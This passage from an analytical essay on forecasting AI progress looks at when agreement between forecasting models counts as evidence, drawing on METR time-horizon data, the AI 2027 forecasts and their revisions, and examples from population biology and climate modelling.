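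Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. Its human testers are usually new to the problem, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold difference applied to OpenAI's tasks, the remaining gap would be a factor of about 3.3, or fewer than two doublings.

The rest could reflect differences that METR acknowledged in its original study. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes several of them: a computer can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few tasks penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource. A test can exaggerate the level of an ability and still track its growth, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. But these differences make the growth rate on real work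 the most important thing to check.

In a note published by METR, a lead author of the original study described further limits. Time horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Developers train AI on tasks that a computer can grade, so a benchmark of such tasks tends to favour AI. Most projects that take people months involve collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained, so it is unclear what a time horizon of several years would mean. The author still defended the long-run growth rate, because the measurements cover tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000.

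Individual measurements are much less certain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy". At four months per doubling, the ends of that interval are 15 months of progress apart.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's other claim, that the 80% horizon on its tasks has been growing slowly. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table gives the time horizons from a logistic curve through each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

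| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data therefore show fast growth at 50% success and slow growth at 80%. The calculation is crude, especially at 80%, where it extrapolates to tasks far shorter than any in the data. A shallower logistic curve can lower the 80% horizon, as in Barry's analysis of METR's data, and this may partly explain Naam's slow growth at 80%. But if the slow growth is real, it matters for the AI Futures Project, which states its requirement for AC at 80% success.

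Another problem is that the average success rate can change with the mix of tasks, even if the AI stays the same. Success varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Such changes could also hide improvement, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder or vaguer work.

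Agents with a short 80% horizon can still be useful. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. People can check an agent's work and try again, which a time horizon doesn't reflect.

Evidence from other companies is mixed. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, but this is a weak rebuttal to Naam because it relies on an index built on benchmarks, a kind of evidence Naam distrusts. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

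The effect on a forecast depends on how many members use METR's data. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If the time-horizon anchor had a quarter of the weight, delaying it by 20 months would move the mixture's mean five months later. If every member relied on METR's time horizons, the forecast would move 20 months later. Even the smaller correction could be too large, because forecasters may already have allowed for the gap when they chose the horizon that AC requires.

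Forecasters could instead add a member that extrapolates success rates on companies' own tasks. Its range would be wide because the record covers less than a year, but it would not depend on METR's tasks or human completion times. If the three anchors' errors have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, the anchors are worth 1.2 independent models. Adding a fourth member whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 with theirs would raise that to 1.6, while adding one with a correlation of 0.75 would barely change it.

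## When agreement between models counts as evidence

Forecasters tend to trust an answer more when several models give it. Whether they should depends on why the models agree. The models might all be right or might all share a mistake, and agreement alone doesn't show which. Biologists and philosophers have argued about this since 1966, and most of their arguments apply to AI forecasts.

### Levins and his critics

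In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins argued that no model of a natural population can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. Every model simplifies, so any result might come from a simplification instead of from biology. Levins's remedy, now called robustness analysis, was to study the same question with several models that simplify in different ways. If they give similar results, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, Levins used three different models to derive the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions.

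Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, asked why such agreement should be evidence of anything. If biologists knew that one of the models was true, any result that followed from all of them would have to be true. But Levins's models are all false, and false models can agree because they share a simplification. Orzack and Sober also objected to the word "independent", because two rival models of one population can't both be true and so are not logically independent, and Levins had not explained what other sense he meant. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, reports their verdict that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

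The philosopher Michael Weisberg defended Levins in 2006 with an example from fisheries. In a classic model, prey *V* and predators *P* change over time according to

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = baVP − mP,

where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators, and *a* and *b* describe hunting and how well predators turn food into offspring. The populations balance at V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. If people catch both species at a rate δ, the balance moves to V = (m + δ)/(ab) and P = (r − δ)/a. Fishing therefore increases the prey and reduces the predators, even though it kills both. The result still holds if the model also limits how many prey the sea can feed.

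Weisberg next looked for the part of the models that produces the result, which here is the way each population depends on the other. Biologists can then check whether real populations depend on each other in that way. On this view, agreement between models helps biologists find what to check, and most of the support for the result comes from observations.

In 2011 the philosopher Wendy Parker asked whether a prediction deserves special trust when climate models agree on it. It would if at least one of the models were probably right about the question, or if the models were much more likely to agree on a true prediction than on a false one. Parker thought nobody had shown either for the ensembles of the time. Research centres had contributed whatever models they had, without trying to cover the uncertainty systematically, and the models left out some of the same processes. Parker did not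 conclude that the predictions were wrong, since climate scientists have other evidence for them, including basic physics.

Jonah Schupbach proposed a more practical test in 2018. Agreement counts as evidence when the new method could have ruled out a rival explanation of the earlier results. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, one explanation was that they were alive. Looking at more kinds of fresh pollen would have added little. Brown tried powdered glass and rock instead, and they jiggled too, so life could not be the cause. Schupbach's test avoids much of the trouble over independence, because two methods can have things in common as long as they differ in the respect that matters for the rival explanation.

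### Three methods that name the same year

Suppose three methods forecast the year of a milestone. Each predicts a particular year with probability 0.8 if that year is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. If one method predicts that year, the odds that the year is right are multiplied by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If all three predict it and the methods are independent, the odds are multiplied by 4³ = 64.

Now add a 30% chance that a shared assumption fails. In that case, all three methods name the year half the time, whatever the truth is. The probability that they all name it is

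- 0.7 × 0.8³ + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.508 if the year is right,
- 0.7 × 0.2³ + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.156 if it is wrong.

The factor falls from 64 to about 3.3 (0.508 / 0.156), less than a single fully reliable method would give. The table shows how quickly a small chance of shared failure reduces the factor, and the resulting probability for a year that started at 25%.

| Chance that the shared assumption fails | Factor on the odds | Chance of the year after agreement |
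|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 96% |
| 1% | 40 | 93% |
| 5% | 16 | 84% |
| 10% | 8.9 | 75% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 52% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 40% |

With a 30% chance of shared failure, adding methods of the same kind stops helping after the second. The factor is 2.4 for one method, 3.4 for two, 3.3 for three and 1.5 for ten. It falls because methods that are each right 80% of the time should sometimes disagree. Ten of them would all name the correct year only 11% of the time, so perfect agreement among ten suggests that they share a fault. Even with three methods, agreement on a year given a 25% chance beforehand raises the probability that the shared assumption has failed from 30% to 62%.

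Replacing one of the three methods with one that doesn't use the shared assumption raises the factor from 3.3 to 13.4. This illustrates Schupbach's point, since the replacement can still give a different answer when the assumption fails. The factor also depends on how likely a failed assumption is to lead all three original methods to this particular year. If that probability is 10% instead of 50%, the factor for the original three is about 11.

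Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real AI forecast, but the calculation shows why forecasters should ask whether the methods would still have agreed if the part they share were wrong.

### The two methods behind *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario came with two methods for forecasting when a superhuman coder would arrive, and both gave dates around 2027 or 2028. One extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", estimated when AI would reach a very high score on the research benchmark RE-Bench, then added time for each difference between that benchmark and real programming, such as larger codebases and less frequent feedback.

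In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long criticism of both methods. The second method also used time horizons for one of its gaps, and both used the same calculation of how much AI would speed up AI research along the way. titotal argued that this calculation did not fit the past well when run backwards. If the calculation was wrong, both dates were wrong, and their agreement would not have revealed the error.

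titotal also objected to the faster-than-exponential version of the time-horizon trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that version, the starting horizon hardly affects the date. If the next doubling takes 4 months, going from a 15-minute horizon to one of a working month takes about 25 months. Starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter would take about 35 months, only ten months longer, whereas with steady doublings it would take 40 months longer. The date thus came mostly from the assumed shape of the curve and very little from METR's measurement of where AI stood.

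Eli Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. They accepted that titotal had found some mistakes, promised to fix most of them, and paid a $500 reward. They disagreed that the mistakes undermined the main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. They initially expected their median to change little, though Lifland later said the corrections might move it significantly.

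The replacement model gave dates about three to five years later. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), this was in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. titotal had been right to focus on that shared part. But the size of the shift doesn't prove that the new value for the speedup was better, and less than a year later there was evidence that it was too low.

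### What the August agreement ruled out

In August 2026 the group's three anchors (time horizon, coding uplift and revenue) gave similar dates for the Automated Coder (AC). Kokotajlo thought the agreement was some reason for more confidence, because he had guessed each parameter without working out the date it implied.

Kokotajlo also noticed that a fourth source agreed. The group estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. He took 75%, which would put AC in mid-2027, and calculated that 60% would put it in early 2028. This comparison overlaps with the anchors because it also measures how much AI speeds up software research.

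The revenue anchor helps rule out two rival explanations for an early date: that METR's test tasks are unusually easy for AI, and that staff exaggerate how much AI helps them. If either error had been large, the dates would probably have disagreed, so under Schupbach's test their agreement fairly clearly counts as evidence against both.

All three anchors used the same projection of AI progress and set only the level of capability at which AC arrives, so their agreement was not evidence against an error in that projection.

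It also could not rule out bias in the choice of parameters. Lifland, for example, had seen the simple uplift model's result before he set his uplift parameters. Someone who has believed in a date for years may also choose parameters that lead to it, even without calculating the result. A stronger test would have had people with different views each set the parameters for one anchor without seeing the other anchors. If the anchors had still agreed, the forecasters' prior views would have been a less likely reason.

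### METR's report from inside Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the work, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that it held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

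METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true factor could well be closer to 1.3 or 3. Its estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the ECI ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when the analysis was done in other ways, according to Bot Mutiny. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

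METR's argument relies partly on agreement, because it found the interviews and staff surveys consistent with a doubling of the pace, but the surveys add little. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded staff estimates of up to 12 times faster work as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Going through the other possible explanations for the rise in the index is more useful.

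| Possible explanation | METR's evidence |
|---|---|
| Faster growth in training computation | METR is confident that this was not the cause |
| Improvements that had nothing to do with AI's help | Probably important in late 2025, less so by October 2026 |
| An unusually slow period before October 2025 | Possible; the factor is 1.4 when models from all developers are included |
| Progress mainly on tasks that are easy to check | Possible; the index consists of such tasks and may exaggerate real improvement |

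METR suggests that the factor of 1.4 may be lower because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The choice between 1.9 and 1.4 matters a good deal for forecasts. If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, a factor of 1.9 implies that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), while a factor of 1.4 implies only about 1.3.

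It seems unlikely that METR simply found what it expected to find. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Anthropic's documents had already given figures of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's higher figure includes newer, unreleased models, but it uses the same index as the Haiku figure, so the two hardly confirm each other independently.

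Outsiders cannot go much further than this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR reports that even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid acceleration who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

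### The November revision

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project changed their forecasts for the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), the milestone at which a company would rather keep AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR sooner than his co-authors did, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030. In November, they all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave AI a 35 to 65% chance of surpassing top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

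In August, the group thought that events were running behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and even Kokotajlo's simulations gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7. That speed-up, which the group later inferred from METR's report, put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

The surprise in November therefore concerned the August forecast's projection of AI progress, which all three anchors shared. The anchors had agreed on when AI would reach a certain level if that projection held, but METR's report cast doubt on the projection. AC has not arrived, so nobody can yet say whether the anchors set its level correctly. But Lifland's August median for AC was January 2030, which was probably more than two years too late if SAR does arrive in 2027.

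Suppose someone in August thought there was a 10% chance that the projection was badly wrong, and that a factor of at least 1.7 had a 30% chance if it was and a 4% chance if it wasn't. Seeing this surprise would multiply the odds of a bad projection by 7.5, raising its probability from 10% to 45%. The right figure is somewhat lower because METR's estimate might itself be too high. The AI Futures Project looked for the fault in its model but reached no strong conclusions.

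The new forecast also relies on several methods. The table gives their dates for SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Straight-line growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to study) | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Uplift estimates and ECI |
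| Growth in the share of research tasks automated | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own chart |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | During 2027 | Assumption that AI can keep accelerating through better software alone |
| Exponential growth in reported uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff estimates |

These methods differ more from one another than the August anchors did, and several leave out the effect of further automation, which would make their dates too late. That is some reason to take the agreement seriously. But most of them rely on about a year of unusually fast progress, mainly at one company. If that year included a single large improvement that won't happen again, all their dates could be too early. Good data from a second developer would help most. The little there is favors later dates, since Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration of its research as a whole.

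The date from Davidson's model applies only if rapid acceleration happens, so the model can't help decide whether it will. The earliest date has a different weakness. To get it, the forecasters kept only simulations with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November, which were fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's. Most of these runs start with AI that already has good research taste, equal in the median case to a median human researcher's. Filtering the runs this way is correct if the model has the right form and only its parameters were off. If its form is wrong, the remaining runs may match METR's estimate for the wrong reasons and be inaccurate after that. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date became later.

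It is also easy to count one source twice. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found near-complete automation of its research plausible by the end of 2027, "lining up with other methods". But the AI Futures Project had used the same kind of data from the same company for its late-2027 date. Their agreement is a useful check on the calculations, but it isn't independent evidence for 2027.

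### When forecasts move together

Sarma and colleagues argue in their review for RAND that forecasters should take a change more seriously when it appears across independent methods. One good reason, besides the usual one for agreement, is that a fixed error shared by all the methods can make their dates agree but can't make the dates move. For example, two models might both give dates two years too late because they use the same old projection of computing power. If both dates then move a year earlier while the projection stays the same, something else must have caused the move.

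The argument fails if a shared input has changed. In January 2026, for example, METR's new task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Any forecast of a milestone 6.4 doublings away therefore moved four months earlier, although no AI system had become more capable. The new tasks may well give a better estimate, but a forecaster should count the improvement once, however many models use it.

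In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates for AC earlier by similar amounts. According to the AI Futures Project, both were responding largely to METR's new tasks and results for newer systems, so their updates amount to little more than one piece of evidence. The group also pointed to the rapid growth in the use of coding agents, which was measured without METR's tasks. That growth made it more likely that AI's coding ability had really improved faster than expected, but it is weak evidence of how far off AC was.

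Epoch AI's tests of acceleration are a better example of what Sarma and colleagues have in mind, since three of its four measures showed faster progress. The change is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one benchmark, even though the three measures overlap. The measures can't show whether AI improved as quickly at work that a computer can't grade.

The changes in November were larger and involved more people, but many of those people were responding to METR's report. If there is a 30% chance that the report is misleading, there is the same chance that all the revisions based on it are wrong together, however many people made them. Mother Jones also describes the forecasters who worry most about AI as a small world, so they are likely to hear and trust the same arguments. Still, not everyone who read the report agreed, and Mowshowitz kept the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

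Mowshowitz also thought that forecasters should have made many of these changes months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for some time. That seems partly right, because the Haiku figure of 1.7 for total acceleration was public before METR's report, although METR added an outside check and its own judgement about how much of the acceleration came from AI. If people change their forecasts when an event gets their attention, many forecasts can move in the same week even if little new evidence arrived then.

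To make changes in forecast dates easier to interpret, forecasters could run the old model on the new data and the new model on the old data with each revision. The first run shows how much of the change came from the new data, and the second shows how much came from changing the model. If forecasters also list the data behind each ensemble member's change, readers can see whether the members' dates moved for separate reasons or a shared one.

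## Why agreement on the end result leaves the path open

Models can agree, for good reasons, on how far AI will have come by some date and still disagree about when most of the change will happen, in what order and why. Growth over a decade is the sum of ten yearly figures, and countless sets of ten figures have the same sum. Similarly, a milestone date fixes only the average speed of progress up to that date.

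### From 1% to 50% by three routes

Suppose three models forecast *A*, the share of firms that use AI. All three start at 1% in year 0 and reach 50% in year 10, but they use different equations, in which *r* sets the speed and *C* is a ceiling:

- **Exponential:** dA/dt = rA. Adoption grows by the same percentage every year, perhaps because each user persuades others at a constant rate.
- **Logistic:** dA/dt = rA(1 − A/C). Growth is almost exponential at first and slows as fewer firms are left to persuade.
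- **Gompertz:** dA/dt = rA ln(C/A). Percentage growth is fastest at the very beginning and declines steadily from then on, as it might if the firms with most to gain adopt first.

With a ceiling of 60% for the logistic and Gompertz curves, all three curves pass through both points if *r* is 0.39 for the exponential, 0.57 for the logistic and 0.31 for the Gompertz. The halfway values are easy to find by hand because each equation contains a quantity that changes at a constant percentage rate. The value of that quantity in year 5 is the geometric mean of its values in years 0 and 10. For the exponential curve the quantity is A itself, and √(1% × 50%) is 7%. For the logistic curve it is A/(C − A), which gives A = 14%, and for the Gompertz curve it is ln(C/A), which gives A = 25%.

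| Curve | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2% | 7% | 23% | 50% | Over 100%, so impossible |
| Logistic | 3% | 14% | 37% | 50% | 56% |
| Gompertz | 7% | 25% | 43% | 50% | 54% |

An ensemble of these models would have no spread in year 10, but its highest forecast for year 5 would be more than three times its lowest.

The path affects how many workers have to retrain each year. Suppose 10,000 people have to retrain for every percentage point of firms that adopt AI. All three paths then require 490,000 people to retrain over the decade. On the Gompertz path, about half of them retrain in the first five years, and no more than 70,000 do so in any one year. On the exponential path, only 61,000 retrain in the first five years, and 162,000 have to in the last year. A programme with 70,000 places a year would be large enough for the Gompertz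 path but not for the exponential one.

Regulators face a similar problem if they schedule a review for year 5, when AI use might still be rare or might already have spread to a quarter of firms. They could instead start writing rules when adoption reaches 10%, which happens after 2.7 years on the Gompertz path, 4.3 on the logistic and 5.9 on the exponential. If the rules take three years to come into force, 30 to 32% of firms will be using AI on any of the three paths. If they take five years, the figure is 41%, 46% or 71%, depending on the path. A trigger therefore makes up for not knowing the path only if the government can act on it fairly quickly.

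In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) made a similar comparison for humanoid robots. They made five growth laws pass through 10,000 robots in 2025 and one billion in 2050, then compared the years in between with a path based on a Morgan Stanley scenario for the US. The exponential curve typically differed from that path by a factor of 7, the logistic by 1.6 and the Gompertz by 1.2. The law they preferred, which has more adjustable parameters, differed by only 3%. In 2040, the exponential curve gives 10 million robots, while the scenario implies about 134 million. Because the scenario is itself a forecast, the comparison can't show which curves will match the real number of robots.

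The curves separate again after 2050. If the exponential one continued, robots would outnumber people by about 2055. The preferred law gives 4 billion robots in 2100, fewer than 40% of the projected human population. That law describes factories that people organise. When Zaccone and colleagues assumed that robots would also help to build robots from 2050, they found that robots would overtake people between about 2083 and 2100 under their illustrative settings. Forecasters who agree on a billion robots in 2050 could therefore expect very different futures, depending on what they think drives the growth.

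### When errors cancel out

Models can also agree on a total because errors within each model offset one another. A well-known example comes from climate science. Past warming depends on *forcing* (how much human activity has changed the planet's energy balance) and *climate sensitivity* (how strongly temperature responds). *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) found that total human forcing in simulations of the 20th century differed by a factor of two between models. Models with higher sensitivity tended to have lower forcing, so the models could reproduce similar warming. Much of the difference in forcing came from the assumed effect of aerosols, which varied threefold. Aerosols are small airborne particles that mostly cool the planet.

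The invented models below differ by the same amount. Forcing is in watts per square metre, and the calculation ignores the time oceans take to warm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing from greenhouse gases | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Forcing from aerosols | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total forcing | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 0.4°C | 0.8°C |
| **Past warming** | **0.8°C** | **0.8°C** |
| Warming if greenhouse forcing rises to 4.5 and aerosols disappear | 1.8°C | 3.6°C |

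Both models match the past perfectly, but one forecasts twice as much warming as the other. This can happen without anyone deliberately adjusting the aerosols, because modellers have less reason to question a model that already fits the temperature record. Averaging models may not help either. Crook and Forster (2011) concluded in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback* that the average of many models probably underestimated the strength of climate feedbacks over the 20th century as a whole.

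AI forecasts could contain the same kind of error. Suppose one model attributes 10 of the ECI's 15 points of growth a year to computing power and 5 to better algorithms, while another attributes 5 to computing power and 10 to algorithms. Both fit the past, and both forecast that the ECI will rise from 161 to 185 in 19 months. If a chip shortage halves the contribution of computing power, the first model's forecast changes to 29 months and the second's to 23.

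Manual corrections to a model's output can also cancel out. In August, Eli Lifland forecast a later date for the Automated Coder (AC) than his model's output. According to AI Futures Project records, he also forecast faster progress after AC than the model's output. These corrections partly offset each other in his date for AI that matches top experts, so comparing only that date with the model's would understate how much he disagreed with it.

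### How fast things move after the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project defines *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) as AI that equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. Superintelligence, the project's next milestone, is AI that is far better than any human. Once AC arrives, writing code no longer holds research back, but a company still needs computing power for experiments and the research taste to choose good ones.

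The simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* range from ones that reach superintelligence within months after research is fully automated to ones in which the acceleration fades until more computing power is available. The fastest runs usually have a feedback loop in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Improvements in research taste can sustain this loop by themselves if they are fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

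A comparison that Lifland posted on the AI Futures Project's blog after the April 2026 forecast shows how separate the two questions are. Daniel Kokotajlo's median parameters gave AC in June 2028, and Lifland's gave November 2029. Lifland changed two of Kokotajlo's parameters to his own values:

1. Lengthening the current doubling time of the time horizon from 4 months to 4.5 moved AC to October 2028.
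2. Raising the time horizon that AC requires from one year of human work to 125 years moved it to December 2029.

The two AC dates were then only a month apart, but neither change affected how quickly AI's research taste improves, the parameter that matters most for the next stage. Kokotajlo's median for it was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Putting Lifland's value into Kokotajlo's settings lengthened the time from AC to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. So two people could agree on AC almost to the month and still disagree by nine months about how long governments would have between AC and superintelligence. By August, Lifland had raised his value to 2.3 because of unpublished tests of research taste, which narrowed the disagreement slightly.

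Three other assumptions affect the speed after AC:

- **Retraining time.** A better algorithm doesn't improve a company's AI until the company has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project added this delay in August, which slowed progress after AC somewhat and made the very fastest runs less likely.
- **Hardware production.** The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, chip manufacture and the wider economy. Mainly for this reason, Lifland's December 2025 forecast raised the chance of going from AC to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. The chance of doing so within one year rose only from 26% to 30%, because new hardware takes time to build.
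- **Serial bottlenecks.** Some steps have to follow one another however many AI researchers a company runs. Brendan Halstead allowed for unknown steps of this kind by giving each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum between AC and TED-AI.

Halstead also capped that gap to allow for faster hardware production. Each simulation had an equal chance of no cap or a cap of ten, five or two years. A simulated gap of eight years therefore stays at eight in half the cases and falls to five or two in the rest, while a gap of two months becomes six months in a quarter of cases. The numbers are guesses, but they show how a model that leaves out both adjustments could have roughly the right median and still give too much probability to extremely fast and extremely slow paths.

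Readers can't find the median gap between two milestones by subtracting one published median from the other. Suppose AC takes 1, 2 or 5 years with equal probability, and the next milestone takes a further 1, 2 or 5 years, independently of the first. The median time to AC and the median gap are both 2 years. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 10, so the median time to the second milestone is 6 years. Subtracting gives a gap of 4 years, twice the true median.

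Real forecasts can have a discrepancy of this size. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt forecasts TED-AI and an earlier milestone, at which a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. His median dates for the two are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years, assuming the earlier milestone arrives before 2035. He also expects faster progress after that milestone if it arrives early, which would shorten the gap further.

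### Tests that tell the paths apart

Forecasters can test the paths before the end result arrives if they choose an intermediate milestone on which the models differ. In the adoption example, a survey accurate to within 3 percentage points could separate all three curves in year 5. In year 2 it could not separate the exponential curve from the logistic one, and in year 10 it could not separate any of them.

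In a spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public for the longest time horizon AI would reach at 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median forecasts were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, so the result could hardly show which group forecast better. But their median dates for an eight-hour horizon were 2030, 2028 and 2037, so results from 2027 and 2028 will be much more informative.

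The experts' answers to the survey's two questions also imply an odd path. The horizon was 1.5 hours at the time, and they expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is about 1.2 doublings. They then expected the next 1.2 doublings, to 8 hours, to take at least three years. Some may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, but it seems more likely that many answered the questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

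Forecasters can learn more from two observations at different dates than from one. This is why the earliest date in the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues moved later when they required their simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November. A run that rises from 1.1 to 1.7 in six months is accelerating faster than one that rises from 1.2 to 1.7, so adding the May observation removed some of the steepest paths.

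An intermediate milestone also has to be observable. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company has to choose between its engineers and its AI coding tools, so nobody may be able to tell when AC has arrived. Lifland accepted the weakness but had found no better definition. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. This would be easy to measure, but falling AI prices could lower the figure even as AI took over more of the work.

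Even a perfectly measured benchmark can't settle every dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Data on real work, like the success rates inside OpenAI, are a better test of that person's forecast than another benchmark score.

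The second kind of test checks the parts as well as the total. Climate scientists compare where and when warming occurs with the pattern each cause should produce, scaling each pattern to best match the observations. The IPCC (2007) explains that an error in the size of a model's forcing or response should therefore not distort the result, provided the model's large-scale pattern is right. This avoids much of the problem Kiehl found, because two causes can add up to the right global average without producing the right pattern.

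AI forecasters could similarly record how much of a company's progress comes from more computing power, better algorithms and AI's own help, and how much time its researchers spend on each stage of their work. Most of these data are inside companies, but Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. That could let them track these measures over time, even if the public sees only a summary.

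**The order of events** can give some evidence about speed before AC arrives. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, research automation will follow AC sooner if AI already has good research taste by then. Greenblatt's experience in early 2026 suggested a slower path. When he used AI to automate research, it often made poor judgements, and he thought its judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. The unpublished tests in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts suggest a faster path, but they used tasks with checkable answers, where AI tends to do best, so both observations could be right. Repeating the tests on research whose value takes months to become clear would do more to settle the question.

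The fourth test is the **response to a changed input**. A forecaster can halve the growth of computing power in every model and see how far each date moves, as in the example with 29 and 23 months. The AI Futures Project now explicitly simulates the training of the leading model, partly to predict the effects of a policy that reduced the computing power available for AI development. If modellers publish such predictions in advance, a chip shortage or a new restriction would test their explanations, though imperfectly, because companies would adapt and other things would change at the same time.

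### What agreement on a total supports

Some decisions depend only on the end result. If several independent models all forecast that half of firms will use AI in ten years, a university can design a long degree course for that world without knowing the path adoption will take. An electricity company can also use the forecast to plan its eventual capacity, but it needs to know the path to decide when to build.

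Agreement on the end result also makes evidence about its parts more useful, because knowing one part narrows the possible values of the others. In the climate example, sensitivity multiplied by forcing must equal 0.8°C. If new measurements put aerosol forcing at −1.0, total forcing is 1.5 and sensitivity must be about 0.53°C per unit. Likewise, if forecasters agree that the ECI has been rising by 15 points a year and then learn that computing power accounts for 6 of them, the other factors must together account for 9.

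An agreed date for AC sets a deadline for any safeguard that has to be in place by then. Planning later safeguards also requires the range of possible gaps between AC and later milestones. Suppose everyone accepts January 2028 for AC, and a system for controlling superintelligence takes two years to build. If superintelligence arrives 1.75 years after AC, work has to start by October 2027. If it arrives one year after AC, work has to start by January 2027, a year before the agreed date for AC.

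## Scoring ensembles against what happened

Once the results are known, forecasters can check a forecast's central value, its range and its probabilities. They need more than one score because the central value can be close to the result even when the range is far too narrow.

### How to grade an ensemble

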